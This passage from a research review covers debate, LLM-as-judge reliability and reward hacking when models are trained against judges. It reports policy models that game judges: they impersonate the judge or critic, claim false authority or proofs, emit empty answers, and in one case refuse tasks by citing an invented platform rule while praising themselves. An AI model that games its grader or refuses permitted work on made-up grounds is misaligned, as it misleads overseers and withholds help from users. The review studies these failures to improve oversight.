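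Where debate helped on code and logic, it mainly made judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. False acceptance was 7 to 10 points lower than under consultancy, while false rejection hardly changed. In a debate about code, a critic can point to a specific input on which the program fails, and the judge can try it. The instructions that Cai and colleagues tested, by contrast, mostly made judges stricter about right and wrong answers alike.

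#### What a useful critic needs

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two code combinations where debate had no effect, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judges checked less once they had a critic to read. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict under consultancy, it had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases. With a critic present, that fell to 16–31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

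The judges that benefited showed their own working in at least 78% of correct verdicts, but that may overstate how independent they were, because a judge can write out a derivation and still repeat the critic's mistake. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that a judge identifies) was 0.875 when its critic was right and 0.466 when its critic was wrong. The team concludes that much of the benefit probably comes from judges deferring to a better-informed critic without checking its claims, despite instructions to verify both sides. The questions a critic gets wrong are also likely to be harder, so the drop can't all be due to deference.

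Replies between the two sides made almost no difference to the verdict. On the three code and logic combinations where debate helped, judges that saw only the solution and one critique agreed with judges of the full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. This fits poorly with the theory, in which replies narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it.

One commenter on the post objected that a critic free to agree with the proposer isn't an opponent, called the set-up a "scaffolded grader", and suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate. The researchers accepted that the set-up isn't adversarial but showed that debate still beat consultancy on other measures. Plain accuracy rose by about 11 points on both logic combinations and by 7.6 points on code with the larger Qwen models. The researchers' two conditions are based on a handful of combinations, and the models that met them were also the most capable,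 so general ability might explain the split just as well.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two consultants work together to reduce their disagreement to a few simple claims that a weak judge can verify. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average and by up to 27.5%.

### People and models as judges of the same debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) returned to assigning sides and measured what judges believed before the debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns. The debaters had no text hidden from the judges, and everyone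 could draw on the same public knowledge.

The researchers recruited people so that about half started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. After a debate, the share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

The human result is encouraging but modest. People who read a debate were still wrong more than two times in five, when guessing would have made them wrong half the time. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. Judging by the percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 members, too few to rule out luck as the cause of the nine-point gap between their final scores.

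Language models judged the same debates with mixed results.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The debates lowered the accuracy of Gemma, a small judge, from nearly three quarters to slightly below chance.

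Most of the models already knew most of the answers, so these figures don't support a simple contrast between people and machines. When the researchers instructed the models to hold true or false general beliefs, which brought their starting accuracy close to the human level, two of them gained from debate. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%. This comparison is also imperfect, because a model told to hold a belief may not respond to arguments as a person who really holds it would.

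When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, debate reinforced the belief it had been instructed to hold. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when that belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and raising it from 11% to 21% when it was false. A likely explanation is that a debate always includes an argument for what the judge already believes, while half of all consultancies present only the other side.

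Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges. This worked for groups of human judges, whose votes rose from 43.1% correct to 62.5%, but votes by copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve significantly. When seven copies discussed a debate among themselves, copies in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and gave them different personas, where judges in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

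### A plain truth against a forceful falsehood

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, deliberately made the contest uneven, whereas Carro and colleagues gave both debaters the same skill and instructions. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from models. One model explained the correct answer in neutral terms. Another argued for a wrong answer with confidence and emotion, and was not allowed to admit doubt. Neither replied to the other. A third copy of the same model read both texts, picked the answer it thought was right and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

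The simplest measure is the share of questions on which the judge picks the falsehood. Agarwal and Khanna argue that a confident mistake is worse than a hesitant one, so they weight each verdict by the judge's confidence:

weighted rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts ÷ total confidence in all verdicts

The combined confidence in a verdict is the judge's own confidence rating, divided by 5, times the probability it assigns internally to its preferred answer. That probability is at least 0.5 because there are only two answers. A judge that rates its confidence at 4 and assigns a probability of 0.92 has a combined confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

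Take a judge that gets one question in four wrong, for an unweighted rate of 25%. If its confidence is 0.9 in the wrong verdict and 0.3 in each of the three right ones, the weighted rate is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 50%.

If a judge's confidence is 0.3 in its one wrong verdict and 0.9 in each of its three right ones, the weighted rate is 0.3 ÷ 3.0, or 10%. The measure distinguishes a thoroughly convinced judge from one making a hesitant guess. But the rate also rises when a judge becomes less sure of its correct verdicts, even if the falsehoods are no more convincing.

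The researchers varied the length of both texts from 30 to 300 words. For most models, the weighted rate was lowest at around 90 to 120 words. Beyond that, it rose again for Mistral 7B and stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. The researchers suggest that very short texts give the judge too little information and that long ones leave more room for rhetoric, but they didn't test either explanation. Most models also did worse on the questions that TruthfulQA's designers had not written to be especially tricky.

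All five models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the models developers now use as judges. A small judge may pick a false answer because of a misconception it already had, and the experiment can't distinguish this from persuasion because it didn't measure the judge's answers without any arguments. Only the false side used forceful language, so the results don't show whether the same style would have helped the true side just as much.

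### Legal questions without an answer key

All these experiments need questions with a known right answer, but developers also use judges on questions without one. Oisin Suttle and David Lillis studied such questions in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of every case, 1,200 in total. Twenty judge set-ups then decided the cases after reading one argument for each party, with the two arguments always written by different models.

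The researchers couldn't count errors, so they looked at which model had written the winning argument. Each model argued both sides of each case equally often on average. If the arguments made no difference, every model would win half the time, so any departure from 50% shows that the judge responded to the advocate. The measure is the size of that departure, so an advocate that wins 75 of 100 contests against a rival scores 0.25.

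With each of the 20 judges, the stronger advocate in a pair won more than half the time on average, from 58% to about 70% depending on the judge. When the best advocate, GPT-5.1, faced the weakest, GPT-4o, it won from 63% to over 90% of the time.

Some of this may be proper judgment, since a better advocate can raise a point that the judge would have missed. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had a model argue against a copy of itself that had also read a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won between 51% and 68% of verdicts in each of the eight match-ups. The content of the arguments therefore affected the verdicts, but most of the margins were small.

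Swapping the order of the arguments, which should not affect the outcome, reversed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Because models also vary from run to run, the researchers measured how often each judge departed from its usual verdict when it saw no arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 8 to 11% of runs, so its 11% reversal rate could be ordinary inconsistency. One set-up of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3% of runs but reversed 18% of its verdicts when the order changed.

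GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting appeared to be the hardest judge to persuade when it read both sides, but it had the highest reversal rate, 82%, when it read only an argument against its original decision. This fits the researchers' view that some small models resist persuasion only because they have difficulty weighing competing arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed its decision in only 7 to 11% of these one-sided trials.

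How an argument was presented also affected the judge's decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11 to 18% of trials when it read the opposing argument with the facts, and in 55 to 66% when the argument came from a user replying to its earlier decision. The researchers attributed the difference to sycophancy, a trained tendency to agree with the user. This tendency may have less effect on a judge that hears two opposing parties, because it has no single user to agree with.

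Human experts disagreed too often to provide a clear standard. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Like the judge models, both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate overall, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, whereas the judge models consistently did. The models may have been reacting to something that lawyers consider unimportant, or two annotators who agreed so little may be too few for a reliable comparison.

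### When resistance is the error

A judge that ignores bad arguments may also ignore good ones. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConvinceQA, a dataset of 27,756 persuasive arguments, to test whether models can judge an argument apart from its conclusion. The arguments cover matters of opinion, harmful topics and misinformation, with versions that take different positions. The researchers told judges to rate only how well each text argued.

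Judges rated a bare assertion that matched what they had learned in training above a well-made argument against it. In 88% of the failures the researchers analysed, the judge had inflated its rating to fit its beliefs. They found the same bias when models graded essays and judged debates.

The judges were asked to assess the quality of the argument, but their scores reflected their prior beliefs about the claims. Relying on those beliefs would have been reasonable if the task had been to decide whether the claims were true. For example, a judge should require very strong evidence before accepting that vaccines cause autism, however well written the argument is. But if a developer used these judges' scores as a training reward, a policy model could get a higher reward by agreeing with the judge than by arguing well.

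False prior beliefs also do harm when a judge is deciding what is true. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 judges with false beliefs became less accurate, even though a capable model defended the true statement in every debate they heard.

Counting only the times a judge abandons a correct view misses its failures to correct wrong ones. For example, two judges might each start with the right answer to 60 of 100 questions. One never changes its mind and finishes with 60 right. The other hears both sides, abandons 10 right answers and corrects 25 wrong ones, so it finishes with 75 right. A test of resistance to persuasion would give the first judge a perfect score and count ten errors against the second.

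## Training experiments with a judge alone

In the experiments so far, researchers either added persuasive appeals to wrong solutions by hand or told a model which side to argue. Training can also produce persuasive text without anyone asking for it.

### How reward turns a judge's errors into habits

In training with a judge, the policy model writes several answers to a question, and the judge scores them. The training program then adjusts the policy model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It repeats this with new questions, often for hundreds of steps.

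Many researchers use a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (the answer's score − the group's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores

An answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

Suppose the policy model writes eight answers to a hard question, and all eight are wrong. Seven are plain, and the judge gives each a 0. The eighth includes a claim that an expert has checked it, and the judge gives it a 1. The average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.35, so the eighth answer has an advantage of about 2.5. The training program receives only the scores, so it reinforces this answer just as it would a correct one.

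On an easier question, the judge might also accept five right answers. The answer with the false claim would then have an advantage of only 0.54, because most answers in its group got the same score. A judge's errors therefore matter most on questions that the policy model usually gets wrong.

Small but consistent training pressure can have a large effect over many steps. Suppose 1% of the policy model's answers contain the false claim at first, and each training step raises the odds of the claim by 1%. The claim would appear in 17% of answers after 300 steps, 59% after 500 and 91% after 700. A developer who looked only at the start and the end might think the model had suddenly learned a trick, although the pressure had been constant.

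### An early result with human evaluators

The best-known early evidence comes from a study with human evaluators, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model imitates human ratings. In one task, the policy model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and in the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer or ten minutes to check a program.

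The researchers had no large set of human ratings for the programs, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem. Their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests, and this reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched each other.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
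|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training than before. On the story questions, the policy model already invented evidence before training, but afterward it invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its wrong programs became harder to read and passed the tests evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

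The size of this effect is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of it to major bugs in the training set-up. The reward models did not receive the story, so they could not check an answer against it. The policy model received a version cut so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. In a rerun of the original set-up, the policy model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. According to the critics, Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

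Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, the full stories and a newer policy model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. The reward hacking also disappeared when they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, although accuracy stayed close to chance. They defined reward hacking as reward that rises while accuracy falls. This definition excludes a policy model that earns more reward at the same accuracy, which is close to what Wen and colleagues had reported.

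The critics reran one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that the effect on people was an artefact. They do show that the set-up encouraged that effect. If a policy model can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognise one, training can only make the policy model's arguments sound more convincing. So the original percentages are a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, where developers try to give both models the information they need.

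### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, replaced the human evaluators with language models. They tested whether judges that reason before scoring provide a better reward than judges that score immediately. Their training requests were open-ended and had no answer key, so they used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9.

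Smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, were trained on the gold judge's scores. They then supplied the reward for training three policy models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Throughout that training, the gold judge scored the policy models' answers to 1,000 separate requests, but these scores didn't affect the reward.

With judges that scored immediately, every policy model ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge eventually fell. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Penalizing drift from the original policy model didn't prevent it either, at any of four strengths.

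The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Policy models trained with the 4-billion and 8-billion versions received almost the maximum score from their own judges, and their scores from the gold judge also kept rising. Reasoning appeared to have solved the problem, based on these scores alone.

When one user asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful, however, the policy model built on Llama 3.1 8B refused and cited an invented platform rule that banned precisely this request. It also marked its response as finished and added a note praising the refusal. Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 of the model's outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

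The invented rule counts as persuasion because it gives the judge a false reason to approve. The false ending is closer to prompt injection because it makes the policy model's own praise look like it isn't part of the answer.

Liu and colleagues had tried to prevent this after seeing similar outputs in their preliminary runs. They put markers around each answer and added an instruction to the judge's prompt to check whether an answer was crafted to win a high score and, if so, to treat it as very poor. This instruction works only if the judge recognises the manipulation. In the published example, the gold judge accepts the invented rule as real, concludes that the answer contains nothing adversarial and awards a 9. The researchers then rewrote the prompt to target this exact strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

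The strategy also appeared late. In runs of up to 1,200 steps, scores from the gold judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who tested the model at step 500 might have seen little sign of the strategy.

#### A high rank on a public benchmark

The strategy worked on a judge that was not used in training. The Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark uses a judge, here GPT-4.1, to compare a system's answers with a baseline system's. The baseline is Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for a set of hard, mostly technical prompts. The table gives win rates after the benchmark's correction for style.

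| System | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a reasoning judge that compares answers | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a reasoning judge that scores answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

A small model that refused its tasks won roughly 90% of its creative-writing comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5. It did much worse on the hard prompts, perhaps because a made-up ban is less believable when the user wants help with code.

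The other trained version did well on both sets. During its training, the judge compared pairs of answers, and each answer's reward was its share of wins against the other answers in its group. This model learned to add requirements to the user's request, choosing ones that its own answer already met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the additions as the user's wishes, which put the competing answer at a disadvantage.

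The result with the scoring judge depends on the starting model. Policy models built on Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B didn't reach the same level with the same training, and Liu and colleagues can only suggest that differences between the base models explain this. They tested the comparing judge only with Llama 3.1 8B. The judges GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the experiment doesn't show how newer judges or judges from other developers would respond.

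### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

Before training any policy models, Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely each small judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers. Alpha is 100 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance.

| Judge used for training | Agreement with the gold judge | The policy models' final scores from the gold judge |
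|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores immediately | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, scores immediately, with marking criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasons, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasons, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasons, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on the fixed set didn't predict how well its policy models would do after training. The 4B judge in the fourth row agreed slightly less than the three judges above it, yet only its policy models went on to score well with the gold judge. The fixed set contained ordinary answers from other models, so it couldn't test the judges on the strange answers that a policy model produces after a thousand steps of training for a higher score.

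The 8B judge in the last row wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning before each score. Versions that imitated shorter reasoning, of about 200 or 43 tokens, gave weaker results, and the 43-token version led to the most severe reward hacking.

A likely explanation is that a judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so a policy model that learns to exploit the copy also learns to exploit the original. The judges that scored immediately had errors of their own, so the gold judge could detect the policy models that exploited those errors.

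Adding a second judge helps less when both judges make the same mistakes. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and each judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If their errors are unrelated, both judges accept 81% of the right answers and 4% of the wrong ones, so an answer that both accept is right 95% of the time. If they always err on the same answers, that figure is 82%, the same as with one judge.

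During training, a policy model that learns from the first judge produces more and more of the wrong answers that judge accepts. If the second judge accepts them too, both could end up approving every answer when none is right, and a developer might take their agreement as confirmation that the answers are correct.

An independent check of correctness, where one exists, can reveal the problem. In mathematics, for example, Kenton and colleagues saw reward from a single judge rise while accuracy fell, as the policy model began using authoritative language and impersonating the judge. Liu and colleagues had no such check for essays and found the strategy by reading the outputs. They recommend adversarial training of judges, regular changes to prompts and criteria, and panels of several judges, but they tested none of these with a policy model.

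### Collapse into empty answers

A policy model can also exploit a judge without persuading it of anything. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to announce a solution and then stop without giving one, and the judge, Qwen2.5 72B, consistently rewarded these answers.

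The judge also had the correct answer in its prompt and only had to decide whether the response matched it. An empty opening gives no reason to think it does, so this is reward hacking without persuasion. A person who read a few outputs would notice it at once. The invented rules in the experiment by Liu and colleagues are harder to spot, because each refusal looks reasonable until the reader checks whether the rule exists.

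Zhao and colleagues then tested ten responses with no content, including single punctuation marks and a blank space, on five sets of questions. The table gives the share of these responses that each judge accepted as correct. Researchers had trained the judges in the last three rows for this kind of grading.

| Judge | Average | Worst combination of response and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
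| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with 20,000 truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, with 20,000 truncated answers added | 0.8% | 5.4% |

Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the models with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more empty responses than those with 7 and 14 billion, which combined low false acceptance with good general accuracy. Asking the judge to reason and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average false acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72B model but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7B model.

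For mathematics, removing the question from the prompt worked much better. The 72B judge accepted 87.6% of the empty responses to elementary arithmetic problems when it saw the question, and none when it saw only the response and the correct answer. When the judge sees the question, it may solve the problem itself and compare its solution with the correct answer, ignoring the response. On two sets of general reasoning questions, removing the question lowered false acceptance from 51.4% to 4.9% on one set but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the other. Judges also often need the question to grade such answers.

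#### Retraining the judge

To build a more robust judge, Zhao and colleagues started from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. They took 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o mini answer them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each answer. These sentences usually restate the task without solving any of it, so the researchers labelled them all as wrong. None of the ten test responses appeared in the training data.

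The retrained judges rejected nearly all of the empty responses. Most of the average improvement came from training on ordinary graded answers, which alone cut the 7B model's average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding truncated answers helped most in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

These judges didn't achieve this by rejecting more of everything. The 7B version's agreement with human graders was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.91 for the model trained without truncated answers. Its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on a public grading test and rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on a harder version of the test.

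The added examples teach a judge to reject responses that never begin to answer the question. They provide little evidence of how it would treat a complete argument for a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that phrases near the end of an answer, such as a claim to have checked the result, might also mislead judges, but they leave those to future work. Ten fixed responses are also an easier test for a judge than a policy model that can keep trying new ones.

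### Predicting which loophole training will find

A judge may have dozens of weaknesses, and a policy model will exploit only some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show that a developer can often predict the first one before training begins. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy model produces it and the judge accepts it. The prediction therefore multiplies the two rates by the number of answers in each training step, which was 256 in their experiments:

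exposure = 256 × share of answers with the pattern × share of those answers the judge accepts

Exposure is the number of answers with the pattern that the judge is expected to reward in one step. In one run, the researchers compared empty assurances that claimed authority for the answer with ones that claimed a proof existed without giving it.

| Pattern | Share of the policy model's answers | Judge's false acceptance rate | Exposure |
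|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 |
| Claim of a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 |

The policy model wrote the claim of authority much more often than the claim of a proof and exploited it first, although a test of the judge alone would have identified the claim of a proof as more dangerous. The exploitation began at step 60. The researchers had predicted step 82, with a likely range of 44 to 153.

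In another run with the same judge, the policy model claimed to have a proof more often, in 1.40% of answers, and this pattern had an exposure of 3.2. Text imitating a system message was more common, at 1.87%, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, so its exposure was 1.4. As before, the pattern with the higher exposure came first, which this time was the claim of a proof.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main experiments that Lyu and colleagues ran with seven judges and 14 patterns. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in six, and the one that the policy model produced most often came first in two. The pattern with the higher exposure also came first in all six runs with only two patterns.

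A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict whether training with it would lead to exploitation, as Liu and colleagues had also found. Of two closely related judges, the more accurate one led to exploitation in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the less accurate one did so in one of three. The judge that accepted almost none of the 14 patterns never led to exploitation.

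#### Hard questions, later takeovers and patches

Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the original policy model solved about one time in six. On easy problems, the judges accepted more than 60% of answers early in training, so an accepted exploit gained little over the rest of its group. On hard problems, it gained about 2.6 times as much. This also fits the dispute over the work of Wen and colleagues, whose policy model couldn't answer most of its questions.

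Exposure predicts only which pattern wins first. Once a pattern makes up most of a group, an answer has to do better than that pattern to gain an advantage, so a rival that the judge accepts more often can take over. In a repeat of the first example, the claim of authority won at step 50, but the claim of a proof followed at step 70 and had replaced it by step 300. In the original run, the claim of a proof had already disappeared from the policy model's answers, and no rival took over.

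The researchers repeated four runs with a fixed rule that blocked a single loophole by rejecting one pattern. All four runs still ended in exploitation, and exposure predicted the new winning pattern in three of them. Blocking the pattern that had won before delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps.

These experiments used one small policy model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The researchers also had to fine-tune the model on examples of the patterns before training began. Only 19 of about 175,000 answers from the original model contained any of the 14 patterns, and without the fine-tuning examples, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. In the two-pattern runs, the examples made up 3 to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data.

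A developer can measure exposure only for patterns that someone has thought to list. The refusals in the experiment by Liu and colleagues took 700 or more training steps to succeed, and a sample of the starting model's answers might have contained no complete example, though it could have contained the parts. Chat models already refuse some requests and often cite a policy when they do, so training may only have had to extend this kind of answer to requests that no policy forbids.

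## Training experiments in which a critic argues back

A fixed rule can block only the loopholes that a developer has already listed, but a second model rewarded for exposing bad answers could look for new loopholes as they appear. This is partly why Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a game for models to play during training. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that training with a critic kept a judge reliable for much longer than training without one. But the critic also learned to mislead the judge, and the team could contain this only by limiting how much the critic wrote.

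### Generator, critic and judge

The policy model plays two roles, with a different prompt for each. As the generator, it solves a problem similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. As the critic, it writes a critique of the solution. In both roles, it reasons before writing, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, then decides whether the final answer is correct.

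The policy model is a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and its weights stay frozen. The judge got 66.7% of the held-out problems right when it solved them itself. The policy model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was grading a stronger one. The team used the true answers only to measure results, except in one comparison run that rewarded the generator directly for correct answers.

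The judge votes eight times on each solution. The generator's reward, r, is the share of votes that accept the solution, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes accept, the generator earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. If a stronger critique had changed two of those votes to rejections, the generator and critic would each have earned 0.5.

Training works on one turn at a time. To train the critic, the program holds one solution constant, samples several critiques of it and reinforces those that take the most votes away from the generator. To train the generator, it samples several solutions, lets the critic reply to each and reinforces those that keep the most votes.

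The critic was usually prompted to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that mattered, but it was rewarded for rejections whether the solution was right or wrong. It often conceded early in training but rarely later. Critics with this prompt ended up behaving just like critics told to make the strongest case against every solution.

Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters that raised judge accuracy by four percentage points. Those debaters argued for assigned answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own. The generator in the new study chooses its own answer.

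### Measuring whether the judge still works

A rising reward can mean that the generator is solving more problems or fooling the judge more often. To tell these apart, the team tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to correctness and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

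The table gives three invented sets of verdicts on 100 solutions, of which 70 are right.

| | Start of training | Generator has learned to persuade | Critic has learned to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: right solutions accepted | 63 | 69 | 14 |
| b: wrong solutions accepted | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| c: right solutions rejected | 7 | 1 | 56 |
| d: wrong solutions rejected | 21 | 3 | 29 |
| Generator's average reward | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
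| MCC | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The formula is

MCC = (a × d − b × c) ÷ √[(a + b) × (a + c) × (d + b) × (d + c)].

At the start of training, this gives

(63 × 21 − 9 × 7) ÷ √(72 × 70 × 30 × 28) = 1,260 ÷ 2,058 = 0.61.

In the second case, the generator solves no more problems than before, but its reward rises by a third. Of the 24 solutions that the judge newly accepts, 18 are wrong, so the MCC falls. In the third case, the critic has persuaded the judge to reject 49 correct solutions, and both the generator's reward and the MCC fall.

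Kenton and colleagues therefore treat a falling MCC as their sign of reward hacking. Unlike Chandna and colleagues' definition, theirs can apply when a policy model earns more reward but its accuracy stays the same.

The measure isn't conclusive without the accuracy figures and the transcripts. As a generator improves, its remaining mistakes may become subtler, and a judge would then miss more of them even if nobody was trying to persuade it. The MCC can also fall just because a judge becomes more lenient. If the judge in the first column accepted 99% of right solutions with the same discriminability, its MCC would drop to about 0.45.

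### Results with and without a critic

Without a critic, the judge's MCC declined steadily. The generator's reward kept rising, while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% through training, about 90% of the generator's solutions contained commentary impersonating the judge or an opponent, and by 60% almost all of them did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

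One late problem concerned a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive during the day in numerical order, and the eighth has been typed before lunch. The question was how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The generator assumed that the ninth letter would always come first, although it might arrive later or already be finished. It therefore counted 128 orders instead of the correct 704. It then invented approvals from a critic and a judge, and the real judge accepted the answer.

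With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. The generator still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but the impersonation no longer appeared in the transcripts.

Some critiques helped the judge as debate is meant to. In one problem about three positive numbers, the generator assumed that a quantity could reach a certain lower limit. The critic pointed out that an equation that needed three real roots had only one at that limit. The judge checked the objection and rejected the solution. In another debate, the critic accused a correct solution of contradicting itself over a special case, but the judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution.

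| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The paper's claim that debate recovers 45% of the gap compares the gain from adding a critic with the gain from using the true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 = 0.45.

This percentage is uncertain because the figure for true answers comes from a single run. If that run's real peak were at the bottom of its confidence interval, 75.9%, the same two-point gain would close about two thirds of the gap. The team estimates a 99.9% probability that the critic really raised the peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

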